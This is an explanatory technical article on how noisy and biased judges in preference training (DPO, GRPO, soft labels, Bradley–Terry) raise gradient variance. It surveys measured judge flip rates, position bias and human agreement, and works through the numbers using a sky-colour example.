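# Noisy judges in preference training: gradient variance, soft labels and Bradley–Terry smoothing

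## Preference pairs, judges and policy updates

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using comparisons between responses. A judge, either a person or another language model, reads a prompt with two or more responses and picks the better one. A training algorithm then makes the winner more probable relative to the loser. Developers rely on this method for qualities that no program can check, such as the clarity of an explanation, partly because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. Judges make mistakes, and a mistaken verdict changes the model just as a correct one does. The amount of damage depends on the rule that turns verdicts into parameter updates.

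The policy π is the model being trained. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible response y, and training adjusts the parameters that determine these probabilities.

Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue" and the policy has produced four responses. Response A is short, correct and plain. B is correct but uses the word "wavelength" without explaining it. C is correct but long-winded. D gives the false explanation that the sky reflects the sea. Most judges will rank A first and D last, with B and C nearly tied.

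### Labels and scores

When a judge compares two responses, the recorded result is usually a hard label, which is 1 if the response listed first won and 0 if it lost. A hard label doesn't show how confident the judge was, so a narrow win and a landslide get the same label. A soft label is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the probability that the response listed first is better. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) introduced the term for preference pairs and described two ways to obtain such a label. One is to average the hard labels of several judges, so the label is 0.7 if seven out of ten vote for the response listed first. The other is to compute the label from scores.

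The standard way to get from scores to probabilities is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and served early on to rank sports teams. It gives each response i a score s_i and sets

P(i beats j) = σ(s_i − s_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. A score gap of 0 gives a win probability of 0.5, and a gap of 1.1 gives about 0.75. If the four responses have scores of 1.2 (A), 0.1 (B), −0.1 (C) and −1.2 (D), then A beats B with probability 0.75 and D with probability 0.92, while B beats C with probability 0.55. The probabilities depend only on the gaps, so adding 10 to all four scores leaves them unchanged.

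Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded verdicts most likely. This works well when every contestant plays often. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites a public arena in which 130 language models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. In preference training, a response is typically compared only once, which is far too little to estimate a separate score for it. Developers therefore train a reward model, a neural network that computes the score from the text of the prompt and the response. It pools evidence across prompts and can score responses that no judge has read.

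### Updates from pairs

Reward models used to be a necessary intermediate step: developers fitted one to the comparisons and then trained the policy to earn high scores from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed that step. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal, which is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before preference training. The policy that maximises this objective has a known form. It multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving that relation for the reward gives

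r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The rescaling constant Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. What remains of each reward is the log-ratio term, the policy's implicit reward. The difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses in a pair is the margin m, and by the Bradley–Terry formula σ(m) is the policy's own estimate that y₁ is better than y₂. DPO fits this estimate to the label ℓ with the ordinary logistic loss:

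L = −ℓ log σ(m) − (1 − ℓ) log(1 − σ(m)).

Rafailov and colleagues wrote the loss for hard labels with the winner always listed first, which leaves only −log σ(m). It is more convenient here to fix the order of the two responses without looking at the label, as Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, do, because a wrong verdict then shows up as a wrong ℓ and soft labels fit into the same formula. The gradient is

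∇L = (σ(m) − ℓ) · β · [∇ log π(y₁ | x) − ∇ log π(y₂ | x)].

The bracket is the direction in parameter space that raises y₁ relative to y₂. The coefficient, σ(margin) minus the label, sets the sign and scale of the gradient along that direction. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so a negative coefficient favours y₁.

At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so every margin is zero, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes. Every hard label then has a coefficient of −1/2 or +1/2, and the verdict on B and C has the same coefficient as the verdict on A and D. With the soft labels 0.55 and 0.92, the coefficients would be −0.05 and −0.42.

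The weights become unequal later in training. Once the policy has reached a margin of 1.1 between A and B, a new verdict for A has the coefficient −0.25 and a verdict for B has +0.75. Rafailov and colleagues regard this weighting as essential because it concentrates training on pairs that the implicit rewards put in the wrong order, and they found that a version without it could make the language model degenerate. But the coefficient is equally large whether the verdict was recorded wrongly or the policy really has the pair in the wrong order. With a hard label, the loss also has no minimum at any finite margin, because σ(m) is always below 1, whereas with a soft label of 0.75 the gradient reaches zero at a margin of 1.1.

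DPO normally trains on a fixed set of pairs, while policy-gradient methods generate new responses during training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a core difference, because the DPO gradient can be computed exactly for those pairs. The gradient still depends on which pairs were chosen and how they were judged, both of which are subject to chance.

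### Updates from groups

In the other family of methods the policy produces a group of G responses to a prompt, each response receives a numerical reward R_i, and the update follows the policy gradient

g = (1/G) Σ A_i ∇ log π(y_i | x).

The advantage A_i is the signed weight of response i. Setting A_i = R_i would give the right direction on average, but if all rewards were positive, the update would push every sampled response upwards, and only the differences between the pushes would be informative. Subtracting a baseline from the rewards removes most of this shared push. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows why this doesn't change the average gradient. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1, so ∇ log π averages to the gradient of a constant, which is zero, and multiplying it by a baseline that does not depend on the sampled response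 still gives an average of zero.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, uses the group's own mean as the baseline. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, estimated the baseline with a second network of about the policy's size, and GRPO does without that network. It also divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R).

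All tokens of a response share this advantage because, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows, the reward arrives only at the end. The full objective adds a KL penalty and a limit on how far one update may change a token's probability. The group mean depends on the sampled response, which is one of the G responses being averaged. This scales the gradient uniformly by (G − 1)/G, or three quarters for a group of four, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

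A program can supply the rewards for a mathematics problem, but for the sky question they have to come from a judge, directly or through a reward model. Only the rewards' values relative to one another matter. Exchanging the rewards of B and C reverses the sign of both advantages, since the two lie on opposite sides of the mean, but exchanging two rewards on the same side would change only the sizes of the advantages. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, therefore goes somewhat too far in concluding that any inversion in the ranking misleads the update.

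Liu and colleagues object to the division. A prompt whose rewards hardly differ has a small standard deviation, so dividing by it gives that prompt extra weight. For rewards of 0 and 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the weight in the limit of large groups as the derivative of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the share of correct responses. This works out at 1/√(p(1 − p)): 2 for a question that the policy answers correctly half the time, and about 4.6 for one that it gets right 95 times in 100. The variant of Liu and colleagues, Dr. GRPO, keeps only the centred reward,

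A_i = R_i − mean(R),

and also drops a division by response length, which had made long wrong answers cheaper than short ones. In their experiments wrong answers became much shorter. The evidence for higher accuracy is thin. In a small replication with a model of one billion parameters, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured 0.529 and 0.544 for Dr. GRPO with two random seeds against 0.526 for standard GRPO, a gain no larger than the spread between the seeds. Both experiments used mathematics problems with checkable answers, so neither tested the division under a noisy judge.

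Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, go the opposite way and discard the sizes of the rewards altogether. Reward models learn from comparisons, they argue, so the order of the scores deserves more trust than the distances between them. The best response receives an advantage of 2, the worst −2, and the rest spread evenly in between:

A_i = 2 − 4 (rank_i − 1) / (G − 1).

The four responses to the sky question show how the rules differ. With their Bradley–Terry scores as rewards, the group mean is zero and the standard deviation is 0.85.

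| Response | Reward, and Dr. GRPO advantage | GRPO advantage | Rank-based advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.12 | −0.67 |
| D | −1.2 | −1.41 | −2 |

With groups of two, GRPO is almost the same as the rank-based rule. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that the GRPO advantage is then +1 for the response with the higher reward and −1 for the other, however large the gap, and zero for both if the rewards are equal. A pair under GRPO therefore provides the same information as a hard label.

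### Gradient variance

Every update rests on a sample. Had the policy written four other responses, or had the judge read the same four on another day, the gradient estimate g would have come out differently. Gradient variance measures this scatter:

V = E‖g − ḡ‖², where ḡ is the average of g over all such redraws.

At the start of DPO training, a judge that picks B over C 55 times in 100 produces a gradient coefficient of −1/2 in those 55 cases and +1/2 in the other 45. The average is −0.05, a tenth the size of any single draw, so one verdict gives almost no information about the right direction.

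Averaging n independent estimates divides V by n. The typical error is the square root of V, so halving it takes four times as many verdicts and responses, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. Variance also limits the step size. If ḡ is the true gradient and the curvature of the objective is at most L, a step of size η improves the objective on average by at least

η‖ḡ‖² − (Lη²/2)(‖ḡ‖² + V).

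The step that maximises this guarantee is the noise-free step multiplied by ‖ḡ‖² / (‖ḡ‖² + V). If V is nine times ‖ḡ‖², the best step and the guaranteed gain per step both fall to a tenth of their noise-free values. A developer who keeps the longer step moves the policy around at random. Choi and colleagues point out that the KL divergence between the old and the new policy grows roughly with the squared length of the update, which includes the noise.

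They also prove that, for given advantages, the scatter of g is proportional to the mean squared advantage divided by G if the responses' contributions are uncorrelated. GRPO fixes that mean square at 1. The rank-based rule makes it 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)), which is 2.2 for four responses and 1.7 for the eight that Choi and colleagues used. Some of this excess comes from the scale of the advantages, since dividing every rank-based advantage by 1.5 would nearly remove it for a group of four. The excess still complicates their main result, that policies trained on ranks overtake GRPO policies at the same number of training steps, because the rank-trained policies also moved further per step. The theorem also treats the advantages as fixed, so it doesn't account for how a judge's errors change them.

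### Ambiguity, error and bias

Two judges can disagree about responses B and C without either making a mistake. One reader minds jargon and another minds length, so a panel that made no errors would still split 55 to 45. A soft label of 0.55 correctly describes this ambiguity, which comes from the responses and the people who read them.

Judges also make random errors, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button or a language model that samples its verdict draws the less likely one. If each label is reversed with flip probability ε, a true preference of p appears in the records with frequency (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). With ε = 0.1, the 0.75 preference for A over B becomes 0.70. Collecting more verdicts brings the average closer to 0.70, not 0.75, but the preference order stays the same as long as ε is below one half. The flip probability can also vary between pairs. Drawing on psychological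 research, Sun and colleagues assume that judges are right more often when the true gap in quality is larger, which would concentrate the errors on near-ties such as B and C.

Judge bias is error that repeats in the same direction. Suppose a judge in effect adds 0.5 to the score of whichever response it reads first. B wins 67 per cent of comparisons when it comes first and 43 per cent when it comes second, so averaging over both orders gives nearly its true win rate of 55 per cent. If the bonus goes to the longer response instead, C beats B 57 times in 100 in either order, even though C is the worse response, and collecting a thousand more verdicts from the same judge would not correct the result.

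A single hard label cannot show which of these was at work. Luo and colleagues prove a limit for the simplest case, in which the true score gap d is known and a label is equally likely to be faithful or reversed. Even the best possible test for a reversal then errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 25 per cent for A and B and 45 per cent for B and C. In their own model, a reliability weight of one half covers both a genuine tie and a verdict that carries no information. Repeated verdicts may not settle the question either. If B beats C in 54 per cent of the records, that could mean a near-tie with an error rate of 10 per cent, or a clear preference of 75 per cent with an error rate of 42 per cent. Telling these apart requires evidence from outside the records, such as an expert's verdict on the same pair.

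## How often judges err, and in what ways

Researchers can measure part of a judge's error without knowing which response is better. They repeat a comparison, either unchanged or with a change that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the order of the two responses, and count how often the judge picks a different response. This works even for qualities like clarity, which have no answer key. But a judge that always picks the longer response would pass both the repeat and swap tests.

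### Repeated trials

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, defines the flip rate as the share of trials that depart from the judge's most common verdict on the same comparison. If the judge picks response A n_A times in N trials, picks B n_B times and declares n_tie ties, then

flip rate = 1 − max(n_A, n_B, n_tie) / N.

Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare a pair of answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. The temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, was at its default of 1. The flip rate, the share of verdicts that differed from the most common one, averaged 13.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini, but few questions were near the average. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on 11 questions and had a flip rate above 20 per cent on eight. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 14 and eight questions respectively. The highest rate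 was 56 per cent, on a reasoning question where the most common verdict was a tie. Yagubyan calls this worse than an even split, but a judge choosing at random among three verdicts would reach about 60 per cent. The study deliberately paired answers of similar quality, so flip rates on ordinary pairs are probably lower.

The same judges also scored each answer separately, 50 times, on a scale from 1 to 10. The two answers to a question differed by only 0.19 points on average for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan plots the flip rates against these gaps and notes many unstable verdicts where the gap is close to zero, but gives no correlation. The link can't be very strong, because the average gap was small and yet each judge gave the same verdict in every trial on more than a third of the questions. Part of the problem is that the answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, which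 leaves little room for a gap. The score for a single answer also varied between trials, with a standard deviation of about 0.6.

A judge's own probability may be a better guide to which verdicts will change. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a model that estimates the probability that an answer meets a given criterion. Over five passes through one dataset, about 3 per cent of its verdicts changed at least once, and the average probability for each of these was within 0.1 of 0.5. However, these were verdicts on single answers, and the result does not show whether a judge's probabilities are calibrated.

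At temperature 0, where a model should always choose its likeliest output, Yagubyan measured flip rates of 2.8 and 7.9 per cent. The paper attributes these to numerical variation in OpenAI's servers. The order of the two answers is another possible cause. It changed at random between trials in the main experiment, and if it also did so at temperature 0, a judge whose verdict followed the order would flip in about half the trials. One question had a flip rate of 50 per cent, which is consistent with this explanation.

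Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the inputs are identical, and how often they do so depends heavily on the judge. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges at temperature 0 compare the answers of ten models with those of an early GPT-4 on the 500 prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark, and repeated this ten times. The flip rate was 0.13 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 5 and 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the comparisons where Gemini's verdict changed at all, its flip rate was about 40 per cent, which implies that its verdict changed on roughly one comparison in eight. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave a judge 800 comparisons 20 times each and concluded that a single verdict is very likely to be stable.

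### The order of the responses

Swapping the order of the responses changes far more verdicts than repeating the judgment does. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) measures how often a judge picks the same position in both orders, and so prefers a different response each time. GPT-5.2 did this on 46.0 per cent of pairs in one dataset and 55.6 per cent in another, and GPT-4o-mini on 78.7 and 48.9 per cent. A judge that tossed a coin each time would pick the same position twice half the time, so chance alone could explain rates of around 50 per cent but not 78.7 per cent.

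Newer judges still change some verdicts when the order of a pair is reversed. In *mimeo* (2026), a study of instructions compiled from experts' public writing, Claude Opus 5 gave the same verdict in both orders on 54 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the experiment and the question, and GPT-5.6 Terra Pro on 54 to 79 per cent. These judges could also declare ties, so 50 per cent isn't the chance level.

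In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used pairs of summaries, contradictory verdicts favoured the second position more often than the first. Chance alone would favour the two about equally. When Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same position in both orders, it chose the second in 794 of 795 cases. The counts were 273 of 300 for GPT-4o-mini and 68 of 106 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured position bias over all pairs, including the many that order does not affect. They collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges at temperature 0 and defined the bias as the distance between the first response's win rate and 50 per cent. On MT-Bench, a set of general questions with human verdicts, it was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The last two were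 among the most repeatable judges, with a test–retest reliability above 0.95, so repeatability does not show that a judge is unbiased. A judge that favours the first response on some topics and the second on others is biased too, but may still score close to zero on this measure.

The bias also depends on how the developer sets up the comparison. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) tested five small models, since replaced by newer ones, as judges of how well responses met a written list of values. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could not declare a tie. In a second run, the judge wrote a separate reflection on each response before comparing them. The table gives the rates without and with this step.

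| Judge | Picked the first both times | Picked the second both times | Preference cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2% → 2% | 40% → 26% | 11% → 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14% → 5% | 7% → 10% | 5% → 3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 9% → 13% | 18% → 2% | 7% → 3% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 42% → 24% | 3% → 3% | 15% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% → 17% | 4% → 2% | 7% → 3% |

The reflections reduced the total order effect for all five judges, but reversed its direction for two of them. GPT-4o Mini switched from favouring the second response to favouring the first, and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from the first to the second. A correction that a developer estimates with one prompt could therefore worsen the order effect with another.

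### Scores that contradict verdicts

A judge that scores one response higher than another should also prefer it in a direct comparison. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, call the failure to do so score-comparison inconsistency. It covers cases where the higher-scoring response loses or ties, and cases where the judge picks a winner between two responses with equal scores. On 10,800 pairs scored from 1 to 5, they found it in 23.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B, 28.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 36.7 per cent for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

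Rounding explains some of these conflicts. On a five-point scale, two good responses may both get a 4, and any preference between them then counts as an inconsistency. Wang and colleagues instead had the judges score out of 100 and averaged all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. The inconsistency rate fell to 14.9 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B and 22.6 per cent for GPT-4o, reductions of about a third and a fifth. The remaining conflicts suggest that scoring and comparing measure somewhat different things.

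People also use rating scales inconsistently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, one annotator's average rating was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. Annotators' rankings correlated more strongly with the group's when they compared items (0.78 to 0.92) than when they rated them (0.71 to 0.87). This gives some support to Choi and colleagues' argument that the order of rewards is more reliable than the distances between them.

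### Preference cycles

If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, its verdicts form a cycle, and no set of scores can reproduce all three. Cycles can come from incoherent preferences or from ordinary noise. If a judge draws each verdict independently from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, its verdicts on responses A, B and C to the sky question will form a cycle about 18 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for three equally good responses.

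The cycle rates that Chang and colleagues report are all below that 25 per cent. They also include an order effect, because a cycle is counted when the judge picks the same position in all three comparisons. A judge that always chose the first response would therefore produce only cycles. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano had the strongest order effects and the most cycles, and both rates fell when the judges wrote reflections first.

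Wang and colleagues use a broader definition, pairwise transitivity inconsistency. It covers two patterns:

- x beats y and y beats z, but x does not beat z;
- x ties with y and y ties with z, but x and z do not tie.

They report the share of response sets that contain at least one such violation. For sets of four, the share was 7.2 per cent with Llama-3.1-70B, 11.7 per cent with GPT-4o and 32.4 per cent with Llama-3.2-3B. For sets of five, the shares rose to 15.2, 24.3 and 54.7 per cent, partly because a set of five contains ten triples rather than four.

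Most of these violations involved ties, and many of the ties were artificial. The baseline procedure judged each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the verdicts differed, so order effects raised the measured violation rate. Wang and colleagues then added the judge's probabilities from the two orders and took the most likely outcome. The violation rate for sets of four fell to 1.9 per cent with Llama-3.1-70B and 2.8 per cent with GPT-4o. Most of these two judges' apparent incoherence therefore came from how the procedure recorded their verdicts. Some training methods remove the remaining cycles before they rank a group.

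### Agreement between people

Human verdicts are the usual standard for judge models, but people often disagree with one another. Papers in 2026 still cite the agreement rates from the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench. As quoted in *MindTailor* (2026), two people gave the same label to about 63 per cent of pairs of responses when a tie counted as a label, and to about 81 per cent of the pairs on which both picked a winner. Yagubyan also quotes a 2024 figure of 66 per cent for Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on pairs of responses.

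An agreement rate of 81 per cent between two people means that between 11 and 19 per cent of labels go against the majority view, whether the cause is error or taste. If each person departs from the majority view of a pair with probability ε, two people disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε). Setting this to 0.19 gives ε ≈ 0.11 if all pairs are equally hard. If people are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the average ε is 0.19.

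Judge models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Norman and colleagues found that all 21 judges agreed with the human labels on MT-Bench between 79 and 85 per cent of the time, excluding ties. On JudgeBench, whose questions have correct answers, the same judges scored from 65 to 96 per cent. The narrow range on MT-Bench suggests that the human labels limit agreement there, since when two reasonable readers disagree about a pair, even a perfect judge cannot predict which of them labelled it.

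Chang and colleagues made a similar comparison with seven people, some of whom were co-authors. They used each person's roughly 400 verdicts to estimate how that person would divide a total of 1 among eight models, and measured the distance between two judges as the sum of the absolute differences between their shares for each model. The average distance was 0.313 both between two people and between a person and a model, but the figure for people includes each person's distance of zero from themselves. Without those seven zeros it is 0.366, so people were closer to the models than to one another on this measure. Part of the distance is sampling error, because each person gave only a few hundred verdicts.

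*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates error from ambiguity and counts unclear guidelines as a source of error. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disputed examples from each of two datasets to find out why annotators disagreed. Many disputes were about taste, format, or whether and how a model should refuse a request, and careful annotators would not resolve these by rereading the examples. The original release of HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets, left out samples with high disagreement, so agreement in published data can look higher than it was.

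This evidence makes it likely that taste accounts for a substantial share, but it doesn't yield a percentage. Researchers could estimate one by asking the same people to judge the same pairs again. Someone who repeats a minority verdict probably has a different taste, while someone who reverses it probably made a mistake the first time. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences, offers another test, based on cycles in the raters' combined rankings. Cycles are rarer than with random rankings if the raters share one weak order and differ only by noise, and more common if they form factions with different but coherent tastes.

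### Which errors average out

An error averages out only if its cause varies from one verdict to the next. Repeating a comparison unchanged varies only the random sampling and the numerical noise, so a majority vote reduces the errors they cause but not any bias the judge has. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the judge's own 50-trial majority 86.6 per cent of the time, the majority of three verdicts about 90 per cent and the majority of eleven about 95 per cent. On the less stable half of the questions, it took 15 verdicts to reach 90 per cent.

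Order effects are a form of judge bias, but they nearly cancel when the judge sees each pair in both orders, as in the sky example. If a developer shows each pair only once, in random order, the bias becomes label noise. Neither response gains an advantage on average, but each verdict becomes less reliable.

Differences between prompts and between judges are also mostly systematic. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The two judges' majority verdicts differed on 7 of the 29 questions. Ayyagari checked 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating an older one. Twelve held in every repetition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight held with every judge that evaluated them. A panel of different judges cancels biases that only one judge has but keeps the ones they share, which a policy can learn to exploit.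 Length may now be a minor shared bias. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. However, they used only one prompt for pairwise comparisons, and an average over all pairs could hide an effect on close ones.

Score conflicts and cycles have mixed causes. Repeating the judgments removes the part due to chance, judging in both orders removes most of the part due to position, and whatever is left is systematic. Differences in taste are neither random nor systematic error. Verdicts from many readers average to the true division of opinion, whereas a thousand verdicts from one judge model reflect only that model's preferences.

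The noisiest pairs are probably near-ties, as Sun and colleagues assumed. The flip rates fit this assumption but don't prove it, because Yagubyan and Ayyagari both used the flips themselves to identify the difficult comparisons. Yagubyan's unstable questions were mostly about coding, writing and reasoning, and the stable ones about knowledge and role play, though with two to four questions per category the differences were not statistically significant. Under the Bradley–Terry model, bias also shifts win probabilities most for near-ties. A bonus of 0.5 for the first response moves the win probability of B over C by about 12 percentage points, and that of A over D by only about 4.

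## How noisy labels raise the variance of a gradient

A judge that errs at random still favours the better response on average, as long as its flip probability is below one half. Enough comparisons will therefore show which way to move the policy, but noise greatly increases the number needed because it shrinks the average gradient and increases the variance around it. Both effects follow from a short calculation for a single pair.

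### One comparison

Recall that if y₁ beats y₂ with true probability p and the judge has flip probability ε, the records show a win rate of

p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use the same relation in *When Human Preferences Flip*, but give each pair its own error rate ε because they expect it to depend on what the annotator is reading.

At the start of DPO training the gradient coefficient is ½ − ℓ, where ℓ is the recorded label. The signal is the distance of p′ from ½, and the variance is that of a coin that lands heads with probability p′:

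signal: p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

variance: p′(1 − p′) = ¼ − (1 − 2ε)²(p − ½)².

As ε rises, the signal shrinks in proportion to 1 − 2ε and the variance grows towards ¼. The variance and the squared signal add to ¼ however often the judge errs, because a hard label makes the coefficient either +½ or −½. At this stage, noise therefore makes more of the individual gradients cancel out without making them larger.

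For a pair with p = 0.9 and a judge with ε = 0.2, p′ is 0.74, the signal falls from 0.40 to 0.24, and the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19. The table shows how many verdicts it takes to bring the standard error of their average down to a tenth of the signal, for this pair and for a near-tie such as B and C in the sky example.

| True win probability p | Flip probability ε | Signal | Variance | Verdicts needed |
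|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 56 |
| 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 334 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 9,900 |
| 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 27,700 |

The clear pair needs about six times as many verdicts, a factor of 2.8 for the weaker signal multiplied by 2.1 for the larger variance. The near-tie needs only 2.8 times as many because its variance was already close to the maximum, but it needed far more verdicts to begin with. In practice developers collect one verdict on each of thousands of pairs rather than thousands of verdicts on one pair, so training has to combine the evidence through the policy's shared parameters.

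*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a related bound for whole prompts. If a prompt's preference variance (the spread of preference probabilities across pairs of responses) is small, its expected DPO gradient can't be large. Despite its name, preference variance measures signal. It is zero when all the responses are equally good, and it is multiplied by (1 − 2ε)² if each label is flipped with the same probability ε.

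Noise also changes DPO's target margin, and more data does not correct this. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows that the average loss on a pair is lowest at a margin of log[p′/(1 − p′)] with noisy labels, compared with log[p/(1 − p)] with clean ones. In the example, the best margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05, so the policy still prefers the right response, but less strongly.

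That reassurance depends on flips being equally likely in both directions. Qu and colleagues also allow the flip probability to depend on which response is really better. If a judge reverses 30 per cent of B's wins over C but only 10 per cent of C's wins over B, B's true win rate of 55 per cent is recorded as 43 per cent, and DPO learns the wrong order.

The factor 1 − 2ε appears in GRPO as well as DPO. When rewards are 0 or 1, symmetric flips shrink GRPO's centred rewards by this factor on average. GRPO then rescales them by dividing by the group's standard deviation.

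### Sampling variance and verdict variance

A gradient estimate depends on chance in two ways, through the responses that happen to be in the sample and through the judge's verdicts on them. To separate the two, write the DPO gradient for one comparison as (σ(m) − ℓ)u, with u = β[∇ log π(y₁ | x) − ∇ log π(y₂ | x)]. Adding and subtracting p′ gives

(σ(m) − ℓ)u = (σ(m) − p′)u + (p′ − ℓ)u.

For a given pair, (p′ − ℓ)u averages to zero over repeated verdicts, so it is uncorrelated with the other term. By the law of total variance, the gradient variance of a single comparison is therefore

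V = E‖(σ(m) − p′)u − ḡ‖² + E[p′(1 − p′)‖u‖²].

The expression on the left is the sampling variance, which comes from the choice of prompts and responses, and the one on the right is the verdict variance. Averaging over a batch of n independent comparisons divides both by n.

Replacing ℓ with an exact soft label, p′, removes the verdict variance and leaves the sampling variance unchanged. Averaging k independent verdicts on each pair divides the verdict variance by k. Neither method recovers the signal lost to flips, because the average of repeated verdicts converges to p′. Recovering that signal would require a soft label equal to p.

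Suppose every pair has p′ = 0.74, or 0.26 if the responses are listed in the opposite order. At the start of training, the verdict variance is 0.19 times the average of ‖u‖², while the sampling variance is at most 0.06 times that average. Exact soft labels would then cut V to less than a quarter. The imbalance tends to grow during training, because the sampling variance shrinks as σ(m) approaches p′, while p′(1 − p′) doesn't depend on the margin. Once a policy has matched every win probability, hard labels still produce gradients, but they are entirely verdict noise.

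Even so, if new pairs take no resources to produce, a fixed budget is better used on new pairs than on repeated verdicts. With N verdicts spread k to a pair, the variance of the averaged gradient is (k × sampling variance + verdict variance)/N, which is smallest at k = 1. Repetition helps when responses take substantial resources to produce. If producing a pair takes as many resources as c verdicts, the best k is √(c × r), where r is the ratio of verdict variance to sampling variance. In the example r is 3.3, so with c = 3 the best k is about three verdicts per pair.

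The statistical argument comes from work on distillation that predates its use in preference training. In distillation, a small model learns from the probabilities of a larger "teacher" model. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) credits Menon and colleagues (2021) with observing that exact class probabilities give a training loss with lower variance than hard labels, and notes that this follows directly from the law of total variance.

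A real teacher's probabilities are only approximate. According to *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, not necessarily the one that picks the right class most often. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) finds that soft labels in general vary less than hard labels, which reduces overfitting, but that a teacher's labels may be biased. Low variance alone is not enough, because a label of 0.5 on every pair has no verdict variance but gives the policy no information about which response is better.

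Measurements of DPO gradients do not yet cleanly separate the variance due to judge noise from the variance due to differences between pairs. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trained a DPO model for one epoch on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and grouped the samples by prompt difficulty and pair difficulty. The variance of the gradient norm was 5.4 times as large in the group that was hard on both as in the group that was easy on both. Prompt difficulty had the larger effect, a factor of 2.7 to 3.2, compared with 1.7 to 2.0 for pair difficulty. These figures can't separate the two sources of variance because, at a margin of zero, a flipped label reverses the gradient without changing its norm.

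*LLaDA 1.5* (2025) uses the same law to split the variance of the DPO gradient for diffusion language models. One component is the sampling variance, and the other comes from estimating the policy's own preference scores, which adds variance unrelated to the judge.

### The weight of a flipped label

Later in training, DPO gives the most weight to labels that contradict the policy, and these often include flipped labels. If the policy orders a pair correctly with probability 0.9, a correct label has a weight of 0.1 and a flipped one a weight of 0.9. A wrong label therefore gets more weight as the policy learns the pair better, which is why *ROPO* (2024) warns that DPO's weighting may amplify noise.

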